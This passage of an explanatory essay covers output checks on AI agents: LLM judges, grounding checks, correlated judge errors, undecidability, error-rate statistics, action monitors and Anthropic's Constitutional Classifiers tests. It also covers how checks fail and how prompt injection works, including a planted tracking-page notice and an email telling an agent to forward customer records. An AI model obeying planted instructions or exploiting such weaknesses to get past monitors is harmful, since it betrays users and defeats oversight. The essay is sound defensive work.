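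But the test favours the allowed lists, because Pal and colleagues used them to decide which messages were acceptable. The judge with only a general description was therefore graded against rules it had never received. The figures also combine users' messages with agents' replies and give no separate rate for the output check. The researchers report a false-block rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% in production. Real traffic probably contains fewer borderline cases than the test, which was built to be hard.

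Uber's check mainly tests whether a reply stays within the agent's job, and answering a refund question is part of that job. A judge given the shop's whole policy would probably flag the phone number in the sample reply. But with only the policy and the reply, it could not verify the 14-day deadline.

### Grounding checks

A grounding check compares the reply with the sources or tool outputs the agent used and tests whether they support the reply's claims. Some versions use an entailment model, a small model trained to estimate how likely one text is to follow from another. In Sinha's version, the software splits the reply into sentences, finds the source passage that best supports each one, and scores the reply by its least-supported sentence, so one invented deadline should be enough to fail an otherwise correct reply.

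The entailment models that Sinha tested were not good enough for this. On HaluEval, a single model flagged every faithful answer when set to catch about 95% of false ones. A combination of two models caught 93% and flagged 57% of faithful answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model used as an LLM judge, flagged only 7% of faithful answers but caught just 67% of false ones. The embedding score, set to catch the same 67%, would still have flagged about 78% of faithful answers, so the judge was clearly better, not just set to a more lenient threshold. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a current model would probably catch more.

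A grounding check of the sample reply should find no support for the deadline in the refund page or the order record. It would pass the phone number, because the order record contains it. A grounding check also doesn't catch errors in its sources, so if the refund page gave the wrong deadline, a reply that repeated it would pass.

| Check | Phone number | Invented deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern for mobile numbers | Stops | Misses |
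| Similarity to the refund page | Misses | Misses |
| ShieldGemma | Misses | Misses |
| LLM judge with the policy only | Probably stops | Probably misses |
| Grounding check with the refund page and order record | Misses | Probably stops |

The shop could combine a pattern for phone numbers with a grounding check. A simpler-sounding option is to give one LLM judge the policy, the reply and all the sources, and ask it to look for both faults. However, extra documents can affect a judge's other verdicts.

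### The same reply with documents attached

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing a guardrail harmless documents changes its verdict on a reply. The researchers took about 6,800 harmful questions, retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each, and had eight language models write answers, about 54,000 in all. Five models then judged whether each answer was safe. Three were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and two were OpenAI's open GPT-oss models, which the researchers prompted to act as judges. Each judged every answer twice, once with only the question and once with the passages as well.

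The verdict flipped in 8.4% of cases on average, even though the answer was identical. The rate ranged from about 5% to 15% depending on the judge. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so the passages are the likely cause.

A flipped verdict can correct a mistake, so the researchers checked 150 flips by hand. In 64% of them, a right verdict had become wrong. If that sample is typical, the passages turned about 5% of all verdicts from right to wrong and corrected about 3%. The net loss in accuracy is smaller than the flip rate suggests, but a developer who tests a judge on questions and answers without documents will not know which verdicts change once the product adds them.

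One passage was enough to cause most of the effect. Random passages caused slightly fewer flips than relevant ones for four of the five judges. Telling the judges to ignore the passages helped all five a little. More reasoning before the verdict lowered the flip rate of the larger GPT-oss model by about 1.5 percentage points.

The policy in this study was about harmful content, which a judge should be able to recognise without the passages, but a grounding check needs them. This is a reason to run the two checks separately and give each only what it needs, though this requires an extra model call.

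### When the judge shares the agent's mistakes

Developers often use the same model, or two closely related ones, as agent and judge. Suppose the agent wrote "14 days" because many shops in its training data have a 14-day deadline. A judge with the same training may find the deadline plausible for the same reason and approve the reply, but its approval would not be independent evidence that the reply is right.

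Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this risk. Take a set of false claims. Let p₁ be the share that the first model accepts as true, p₂ the share that the second accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and positive if the models tend to accept the same false claims. The share that both accept is

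p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the agent accepts 10% of false claims and the judge accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, about 2.5% do. The judge then misses about a quarter of the false claims that the agent believes, instead of one in twenty, even though it still accepts only 5% of false claims overall. A catch rate measured on other models' mistakes may therefore overstate how many of this agent's mistakes the judge will catch.

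A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on true and false statements, and the average correlation between two models' written verdicts was 0.25. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors are more alike when the models share a developer or an architecture, and when both are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

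Using a judge from a different company may reduce shared errors less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models within and across families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity instead of its written verdicts. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the models' individual error rates accounted for the rest. Two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes, so a developer should generally prefer an accurate judge to one that is merely different.

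The study is limited because both models judged the same fixed statements, whereas a real judge assesses text that the agent wrote. The researchers expect that errors may be more correlated in that case. However, a judge that can read the refund page doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training about shops in general.

Changing the type of judge does not guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with another kind of automated grader from two other vendors. The LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of these graders, even when given instructions about its known weaknesses. The study could not establish why. Larger panels have the same problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading models voting together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

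A developer can find some shared errors without paying people to label replies. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a statement and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts. It can't expose cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

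A separate problem is that LLM judges favour text they wrote themselves, as a 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues found. *Great Models Think Alike* warns that judges' bias towards models similar to themselves could grow as models become more alike. This should matter most for loose policies, such as a requirement that replies be clear and helpful, since checking for something specific like a phone number leaves little room for preference. As a precaution, Uber's researchers had a model from a different family write the test messages for their judge.

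### Turning the policy into logic

Some newer checks use a language model only to translate text into rules and facts, and a separate program determines whether the reply is acceptable. Before launch, a model turns the written policy into formal rules, such as "if a reply states a deadline, the refund page must state the same deadline". When a reply arrives, a model extracts the relevant facts, for example that the reply states a deadline of 14 days and the refund page states none. A solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then finds that the reply breaks the rule. Given the same rules and facts, the solver reaches the same verdict every time.

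*Neuro-Symbolic Verification* tested a system of this kind, called NSVIF, on whether replies followed their instructions. The methods it was compared with, including GPT-4.1 as a judge, had error rates of around 10% for passing bad replies, rejecting good ones, or both. NSVIF made far fewer errors of both kinds. It still rejected 18 good replies, each time because of a mistake by a language model, not the solver. Twelve involved questions of meaning that the system had left to GPT-4.1. In four more, the system failed to write a program for the check and fell back on an LLM judge, which was wrong. In another, the model had added a requirement that was not in the instructions.

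How much a logic solver helps depends on the policy. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) reports significant gains over ordinary LLM judgement on objective rules, using a fraction of the computation. On subjective rules the gains were limited, because the model often extracted the wrong facts. A solver can compare two deadlines, but it relies on a model to judge whether a message is meant to cause harm.

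Translating the policy can also go wrong. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes a formal specification of each rule, a program to enforce it, and then a proof in the language Lean that the program matches the specification. The proof does not show that the specification matches what the policy's writers meant. *FOL-Proof* (2026) notes that language models often mistranslate ordinary sentences into logic. To catch these errors, it produces a second translation using fixed grammatical rules and uses a solver to test whether the two are equivalent. When the solver cannot tell, the system gives no verdict, and somebody has to decide whether to trust the translation.

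## Can a check turn "usually acceptable" into "always acceptable"?

Developers often defend output checks with an argument about guarantees. The website Understanding Data puts it briefly: models usually follow their instructions, but "usually" is "not a property you can build on". Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. A guarantee that a product meets its policy covers every reply that users see.
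2. A language model meets the policy on each reply only with some probability.
3. The model alone therefore cannot support the guarantee.
4. Whatever does support the guarantee must act on every reply before display.
5. A product that offers the guarantee therefore needs something like an output check.

The second premise is sound. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) points out that a GPT-type model gives every possible next word a probability above zero, so any text has some chance of appearing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that many questions have a small chance, often below 1%, of drawing out a harmful answer that the model normally refuses to give.

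Turning off random sampling removes some of these chances but still doesn't guarantee that every reply will be acceptable. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains that engineers use probabilities even for software that always gives the same output for the same input, because nobody knows in advance which inputs trigger a fault or which inputs users will send.

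The argument therefore shows that a guarantee needs something besides the model. It doesn't show that an output check is enough, because the second premise may be true of the check as well. An LLM judge is right only with some probability, so by the same reasoning it cannot support the guarantee either. Nor can a second judge that checks the first. The argument succeeds only if four conditions hold:

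- The policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer for every possible reply.
- The check is exact: it stops every forbidden reply and passes every permitted one.
- Every route to the user's screen passes through the check.
- The check fails closed, so the program withholds the reply if the check crashes or runs out of time.

To guarantee that no forbidden reply is ever shown, a check must block every forbidden reply, but it doesn't have to be exact, because it can also block some permitted ones. A check that blocks everything would meet that guarantee, so a useful product also needs the check to let nearly all permitted replies through.

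The last two conditions are ordinary engineering problems, and they are easy to get wrong. Suppose an exact check times out on one reply in 10,000, and the program shows those replies anyway. If the agent writes 100,000 replies a day and 2% are unacceptable, ten replies a day go unchecked, and a user sees an unacceptable one about every five days.

### "No 16-digit number" and "no personal data"

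Suppose a shop wants to keep payment card numbers out of its agent's replies, so it forbids any run of 16 or more digits. A program can read the reply one character at a time and count the digits 0 to 9. It ignores spaces and hyphens, and resets the count to zero at any other character. If the count reaches 16, the reply fails. The program always finishes, and its verdict is right for every reply, including one an attacker designed to fool it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that an exact check exists for every policy of this type, which bans certain patterns of characters.

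The guarantee applies only to what the rule covers. Some payment cards have 15 digits, and an agent could write a 16-digit number out in words. The check would let both through and would block a harmless 16-digit order number. It would be following the policy correctly in all three cases, but the policy fits the shop's purpose poorly.

Understanding Data gives another example, in which a few lines of code collect the source labels in a reply and check that the model received each source. The code catches every invented label in the expected format, but it misses invented sources mentioned in ordinary prose and does not test whether a real source supports the claim.

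"No personal data" is much harder to check. The sentence "The tenant at number 12 has paid late again" identifies someone to a reader who knows the street, but perhaps not to anyone else. The text alone is not enough to determine whether it breaks the policy, because the policy does not specify which readers count. Amer and colleagues note that a policy becomes a definite set of forbidden texts only when somebody specifies it, and that the wording determines whether exact enforcement is possible. As it stands, "no personal data" is too vague for anyone to prove it decidable or undecidable.

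A developer can replace the phrase "no personal data" with a list of patterns, such as email addresses and phone numbers. GOV.UK Chat does this when it screens users' questions. A check for the listed patterns can be exact, but the developer can then guarantee only that no reply contains one of them. Advertising "no personal data" would still promise more than that.

### When an exact check can exist

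Even a perfectly precise policy may have no exact check. Amer and colleagues treat a model as a program that takes a prompt and a set of random choices and produces a text. They treat a check as a program that reads the prompt and the text, always finishes, and either blocks or passes the text. They assume that the model can produce any finite string, given some prompt and some random choices. Their Theorem 1 states that, under this assumption, an exact check exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

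One half of the proof is short. If an algorithm can decide whether any given reply satisfies the policy, the developer can run it on each reply as an exact check.

For the other half, suppose someone has an exact check and wants to know whether a text is forbidden. They run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, one after another, until it produces the text. The search must end, because the model can emit any string. They then give the prompt and the text to the check, which returns the right verdict because it is exact. Together, the search and the check decide the policy for any text. No algorithm can do that for an undecidable policy, so such a policy can have no exact check.

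The result applies to every check, including LLM judges. Any check for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes, so a developer can't fix them one by one. If there were only finitely many, the developer could correct them all and end up with an exact check, which is impossible. A check that stops all forbidden replies must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

### Policies that no algorithm can decide

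A policy that forbids exactly the false statements of arithmetic is undecidable. An algorithm for it would let a machine list all the true statements, and Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no machine can do this. The policy becomes decidable if the statements involve only addition.

Another example matters for coding agents, whose replies may be programs. Suppose the policy forbids programs that would delete the user's files. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. But a program could run another program to the end and then delete the files. It would break the policy only if the other program finishes, so an algorithm that could judge every program correctly under this policy could also tell whether any program finishes, which is impossible.

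Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that goes through the even numbers, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unproved when the paper appeared, no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. It passed test runs of up to a million steps but could still misbehave later. The same kind of test caught a program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, at step 1,001.

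Amer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can recognise every message that would lead its recipient to do harm. But the proof assumes a recipient that follows any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. They say the result is not a theorem about persuasion.

The proofs therefore have less to do with customer service than the paper's title suggests. Nobody has shown that "no financial advice" is undecidable. It is hard to check because it is vague, like "no personal data". The invented 14-day refund deadline in the shop's reply is different, because a check can compare it with the refund page.

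A better-known and broader result comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which extends Gödel's theorem to guardrails and concludes that, whatever the policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt.

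The proof does not seem to support such a broad conclusion. It concerns statements such as "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n", and shows that no checker can verify all the true ones. But a guardrail can block a prompt without verifying any such statement. The digit counter, for example, stops every 16-digit number without using any information about the shortest program that could produce the reply. Vassilev also argues that real systems have far fewer rules than there are possible attacks, but one short rule can cover a huge number of texts. Attackers may well keep finding prompts that work, but evidence for that has to come from experience with real systems.

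### Limits on length and time

Theorem 1 assumes that replies can be any length, but real products limit their length. With a limit, only finitely many replies are possible, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would be an exact check. Amer and colleagues accept this exception, but add that if the policy is undecidable without a limit, no single algorithm can produce the right check for every limit.

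The exception is little help in practice if building the check requires making the list, because with 100 different characters there are 10^2000 possible replies of exactly 1,000 characters. A particular policy may still have a much shorter exact check, as the digit counter shows.

Limiting time has a similar effect. Suppose the policy forbids only programs that delete files within their first T steps. A check can run each program for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and see whether it deletes any files. Pérez-Acle proves that no check can always be right and also be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the check on itself, then deletes files if the check passes it and does nothing if the check blocks it. A check that answers well before the time limit is therefore wrong about this program.

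Ordinary programs rarely cause such trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and about 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test run missed 30% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but a 128-step run missed none. Random programs may not resemble the code that agents write, but the experiment supports Pérez-Acle's view that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical".

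An exact check may also exist but take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, using time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone completes a long computation. Assuming secure puzzles of this kind exist, they construct, for any language model, a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's replies are harmful but no efficient check can distinguish them from the first model's. This remains true even if the check runs longer than the model.

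Ball and colleagues designed both the second model and the standard of harm for the proof, so the result does not show that ordinary replies are hard to check. They note that an output check is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their result is more relevant when the harm is difficult to work out from the text, as in a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

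### Watching actions instead of text

A monitor watches a program's actions as it runs and can stop the program before its next action. In a matching theorem, Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden.

This condition is often easy to meet. If the shop forbids refunds above £100, a monitor can read the amount in each call to the refund tool and block the call if the amount is over the limit. It doesn't have to predict what the agent will do later, which is where a check on a program's text fails. The guarantee depends on the monitor checking every call and being able to stop it, so it fails if the agent can also send money through an unmonitored tool.

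The theorem doesn't make replies any easier to judge. Showing a reply is also an action, but whether it is forbidden depends on the text, so a monitor would have to judge the text just as an output check does. The shop can use a monitor to guarantee that its agent never refunds more than £100 through the monitored tool, but not that the agent never describes a refund misleadingly.

### What the theorems leave open

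None of these results shows how often a check makes mistakes in ordinary use, and Amer and colleagues warn against reading them that way. A check can make infinitely many mistakes on texts that the agent will almost never write.

They show that a check can do this for any policy and any fixed pattern of use. For any tiny share δ, there is a finite set of texts that covers all but less than δ of what the agent writes. A check that passes the permitted texts in this set and blocks everything else never shows a forbidden reply, and the probability that it blocks a permitted one is less than δ. Nobody could build such a check by hand for a real agent, because they would need the right verdict for every text in the set. But since the check exists in principle for any δ, undecidability does not force a minimum error rate.

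This reasoning holds for a fixed pattern of use, but attackers can search for texts that the check gets wrong, however rare those texts are in normal traffic.

### An imperfect check on 100,000 replies

The error rate of a real check therefore needs to be measured. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 replies a day, 2% of them unacceptable, and the check has a catch rate of 90% and a false-block rate of 1%.

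| | Written | Stopped | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable replies | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Acceptable replies | 98,000 | 980 | 97,020 |

The check reduces the unacceptable replies that reach users from 2,000 to 200 a day, an error rate of 0.2%. It also wrongly withholds 980 acceptable replies a day. How much that matters depends on what those users get instead. To let through only one unacceptable reply a day, the check would have to catch 99.95% of them. To let through only one a year, it would have to catch about 99.9999%.

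*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same kind of multiplication to turn a measured failure rate into an expected number of failures. It repeats the calculation with three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful replies, the next adds replies that should have been refusals, and the broadest adds gibberish. A company that reports "200 failures a day" therefore has to specify what it counted.

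The figure of 200 also assumes a 90% catch rate on this particular agent's unacceptable replies. An LLM judge that reached 90% on other texts will do worse here if it shares the agent's mistakes, and the formula from the previous section shows by how much. Suppose the agent answers 2% of questions unacceptably, and the judge would miss an unacceptable answer on 10% of questions. If the correlation between these two kinds of error is ρ, the share of questions on which both go wrong is

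0.02 × 0.10 + ρ√(0.02 × 0.98) √(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.002 + 0.042ρ.

| Correlation (ρ) | Unacceptable replies shown per day |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 410 |
| 0.1 | 620 |
| 0.2 | 1,040 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 triples the number of unacceptable replies shown. Researchers have measured higher correlations between language models, but they used fixed true-or-false statements, so the values may not apply to an agent's replies. A developer can avoid estimating the correlation by measuring how often the check catches the agent's own unacceptable replies.

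A second check also helps less if it tends to miss the same replies as the first. If it catches 90% of what the first one misses, the 200 missed replies fall to 20. If both checks miss the same replies, the number stays at 200. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) similarly points out that simply multiplying the success rates of layered safeguards that depend on the same language model assumes that their failures are independent. Using another type of judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found only small gains from passing cases from one type to the other.

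### The rule of three

A check can catch every unacceptable reply in a test and still have a miss rate above zero, because a check that misses a few unacceptable replies in a thousand will often miss none in a short test.

If a check misses a share p of unacceptable replies, and the tests are independent, its chance of catching all n unacceptable replies in a test is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this result, known as the rule of three, a check that misses nothing in n tests could still have a miss rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

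| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 604 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that ten clean trials are too few to rule out an agent that gets one action in four wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) states that 2,995 clean cases are needed to show an error rate below one in a thousand.

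The 604 comes from a test in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026). Language models translated written descriptions into SysML v2, a language for engineering designs, and a program checked whether each result followed the language's rules. On the first attempt, 309 of 604 results passed. When the models could use the program's error reports to revise their work, all 604 eventually passed. This is strong evidence that the method works, but it is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.5%, or 500 failures in 100,000 attempts. A design that passes can also still misrepresent the original description, because the program checks only whether it follows the language's rules.

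To demonstrate the 99.95% catch rate that lets through only one unacceptable reply a day, the shop would have to test the check on about 6,000 unacceptable replies without a miss. Since only 2% of replies are unacceptable, people would have to label about 300,000 ordinary replies to find that many. If the check missed one, the highest miss rate consistent with the test would rise from about 3/n to 4.7/n, where n is the number of unacceptable replies tested, and the shop would need about 9,500 of them.

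### What a clean test depends on

The rule of three gives a valid limit only if the tests resemble the intended use, the results are independent, the grading is accurate, and the system stays the same afterwards. Zhao sets out these conditions for software in general.

Test cases are often not independent because they resemble one another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives the example of invoices from one supplier's template. Testing a thousand of them may reveal little more than testing a few, because software that reads one correctly will probably read the rest correctly too. The same applies to a thousand refund questions with slightly different wording.

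*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* describes another problem, in which an agent is allowed to act alone after a human reviewer has approved a run of its actions. If the reviewer was rejecting the bad ones, the clean record is evidence of the reviewer's reliability but provides little evidence of the agent's.

A test designed to find faults doesn't measure how often they cause failures. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure on average only once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. A red team that finds 50 ways past an output check has done useful work, but it hasn't measured the residual error rate. A clean sample of ordinary replies, in turn, provides little evidence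 of how well the check withstands attackers.

A policy with several rules needs more evidence. If a developer calculates a separate 95% limit for each of ten rules, and the tests are independent, the chance that all ten limits are correct may be only 60%. To be 95% confident in all ten, the developer can use 99.5% confidence for each, which raises each limit from about 3/n to 5.3/n.

Jones and colleagues use a test to predict risk across far more questions than it contains, though this requires an extra assumption. For each question, they estimate the probability of a harmful answer rather than recording only whether the model gave one. They then transform the ten highest probabilities, fit a line to them, and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of questions. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk in 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were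 within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse tests, the method underestimated the worst risk about a third of the time. A developer can use such a forecast as a warning that rare failures are likely, but it is too rough to certify that they won't happen.

### Is a measured error rate good enough?

A natural reply to the guarantee argument is that a check doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If it reduces unacceptable replies from 2,000 to 200 a day, users are better off in that respect even if no one can promise zero. Measuring the rate of unacceptable replies also lets a developer compare two checks, set a limit on complaints, or decide that a product isn't ready.

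Researchers can even give a statistical guarantee about such a rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes an LLM judge that can decline to give a verdict when it is uncertain. The method counts the judge's errors on a set of labelled cases and calculates an upper limit on its error rate for the cases where it gives a verdict. The paper proves that the true rate is within this limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee covers only the error rate, so any individual verdict may still be wrong.

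The reply is right about the value of checking, but accepting it means giving up the original promise that the agent's output would always be acceptable. Stopping 1,800 errors does not help a customer who loses money because of one of the 200 that the check missed.

Understanding Data recommends treating a model-based check as one signal, not as the gate that decides whether a reply goes out. That is good advice when an exact check exists for the same rule. But no exact check exists for a policy such as "no misleading advice", so an LLM judge with a measured error rate may be the best gate a developer can get. Without that gate, all 2,000 unacceptable replies would go out.

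Amer and colleagues suggest writing such a policy as a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker. The shop could then guarantee that no reply contains a run of 16 digits, provided that every reply passes through the counter and the counter fails closed. For misleading advice, it could publish the rate it measured, the date and the kind of questions it tested, and measure again whenever it changes the model.

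## What can an output check do when someone tries to make the agent misbehave?

A measured error rate applies only to the kind of use the developer tested, and attackers deliberately use the agent in other ways. An adversarial prompt is text written to make a model break its rules. It can reach an agent through the user's message or material the agent reads while it works.

A customer might message the shop's support agent to try to get another customer's details. Developers call this a jailbreak or a direct prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in material the agent will later open, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists emails, webpages, uploaded files, code repositories and tool responses as possible sources of these instructions.

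Planted instructions put ordinary users at risk, while a jailbreak requires a user who is trying to make the agent misbehave. A user whose agent reads planted instructions has done nothing unusual and has no reason to distrust the reply. Before GOV.UK Chat's first pilot, the Government Digital Service told the public that a typical user was highly unlikely to see harmful output, because only people who set out to make the tool misbehave would get it. That reasoning is fair for jailbreaks but doesn't cover planted instructions.

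### Why it helps to check the reply

An attacker can word a forbidden request in countless ways, and an input guardrail has to recognise each of them. An output check tests what the agent wrote, however the attacker worded the request.

Suppose an attacker puts a false notice on a courier's tracking page, telling customers to call a number to release their parcel. A shop's agent reads the page and copies the number into its reply. The shop forbids phone numbers in replies, so its pattern check blocks the reply, even though the developer who wrote the pattern had never considered this kind of attack. A grounding check would pass the reply because the attacker wrote one of the sources the check relies on.

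Pal and colleagues at Uber found that an LLM judge caught 97.0% of adversarial messages when given the revised list of allowed purposes, and 92.6% when given only a general description of the assistant. Attacks were easier to catch than harmless requests outside the assistant's job. But the researchers produced many of the attacks from fixed templates, partly because their language model refused to write any. The 97.0% therefore measures performance against known patterns rather than against a person who adapts after each refusal.

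The model Uber chose as its judge approved 15% of a general set of adversarial messages, while two others it tested approved only 7%. One of those two rejected between 7% and 15% of legitimate messages, and the other was too slow for Uber's time limit. The chosen model approved at least 99% of legitimate messages. The choice is understandable because nearly all of a ride company's customers are honest, but it lets more adversarial messages through.

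### What the attacker still controls

The attacker can influence the reply as well as the request, and may get a harmful reply that is hard to recognise as harmful. This is a particular problem for a check that receives only the reply, since "Yes, that is the right amount" could refer to flour or poison.

Harm can also build up over several replies. Suppose the shop's policy forbids giving out a customer's full address. One reply confirms the town, a later one the street and another the house number. Each reply passes because none contains the full address. A check that receives the whole conversation could detect the pattern, but not if the attacker asks in three separate conversations. Pal and colleagues did not test attacks spread over several messages, but they plan a version of their guardrail that takes earlier messages into account when judging each new one.

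Planted instructions may make an agent do something harmful without changing its reply. Suppose an agent reads an email containing an instruction to forward customer records to an outside address. It forwards them, then gives its user an accurate summary of the inbox. The output check correctly passes the summary, because nothing in it breaks the policy. To prevent this harm, the developer needs a monitor on the tool that sends email. The monitor could block messages to any address that isn't on an approved list.

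### A thousand tries

An attacker who fails can try again, and may need only one success. If each try independently has a 0.1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

| Chance of success per try | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries | Tries for an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.99% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 63% | about 690 |
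| 0.01% | 9.5% | about 6,900 |

Software can send 1,000 messages quickly. Planted instructions can take even less effort to repeat, since one web page that 1,000 agents read gives an attacker 1,000 tries.

An attacker's repeated attempts are not independent, which can help the defender. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for planted instructions against Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have passed 90% after about a dozen. Some targets were probably much harder than others, so an attacker who had already failed many times against one of them was unlikely to succeed on the next try. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

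An attacker who finds a message that works can reuse and share it, and its chance of success is then far higher than 0.1%. The damage depends partly on how quickly the defender notices. OpenAI combines its models' own refusals with classifiers, and also looks for abuse afterwards to disrupt the people responsible. If a company closes an account after 50 failed attacks, its check doesn't have to withstand 1,000 from that account. Closing accounts is less useful against planted instructions, because the attacker may not have one.

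### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of classifiers that it built to withstand determined attackers. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content. Language models use the constitution to write many training examples for the classifiers. When the policy changes, developers can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

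*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presented the original system, in which one classifier tested the user's message and another tested the reply as the model wrote it. The output classifier countered many common jailbreaks, and the input classifier was meant to block attempts to get around the output classifier. Anthropic reports that the system cut the jailbreak success rate to 4.4% in automated tests. It refused 0.38% of live traffic and added 23% to the computing cost.

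In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit the use of separate classifiers for requests and replies, because some harmful replies looked harmless without the request. The researchers therefore tried a single classifier that judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It checks the reply in batches as the model writes, so it can stop a reply before it is finished.

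To test the designs, Anthropic offered rewards to people who could find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject. The attackers had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against checklists. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk flaw if more than five of its eight answers scored at least half as well as an unprotected model's.

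| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Live traffic refused | Computing overhead, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
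| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The last row is the production system. Its probe is a simple calculation on the internal activity of the model that is writing the reply. The model has already produced those numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing and can run on every exchange. If its score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, examines the exchange as well. This happened with about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines the two scores:

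final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe and the classifier gave less similar scores than two classifiers did, which helps explain why combining them caught more attacks than using either one alone. Combining two external classifiers improved results only modestly. A developer adding a second check may therefore gain more from one that uses different information than from another model reading the same text.

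Anthropic says the production system adds about 1% to the computing needed, compared with 23% for the 2025 system. It also produces few false blocks, since it refused only 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. At 100,000 queries a day, that is 50 refusals, some of them presumably correct. The new design accounts for only part of the fall from 0.38%, because the updated version of the old design in the first row refused only 0.073%.

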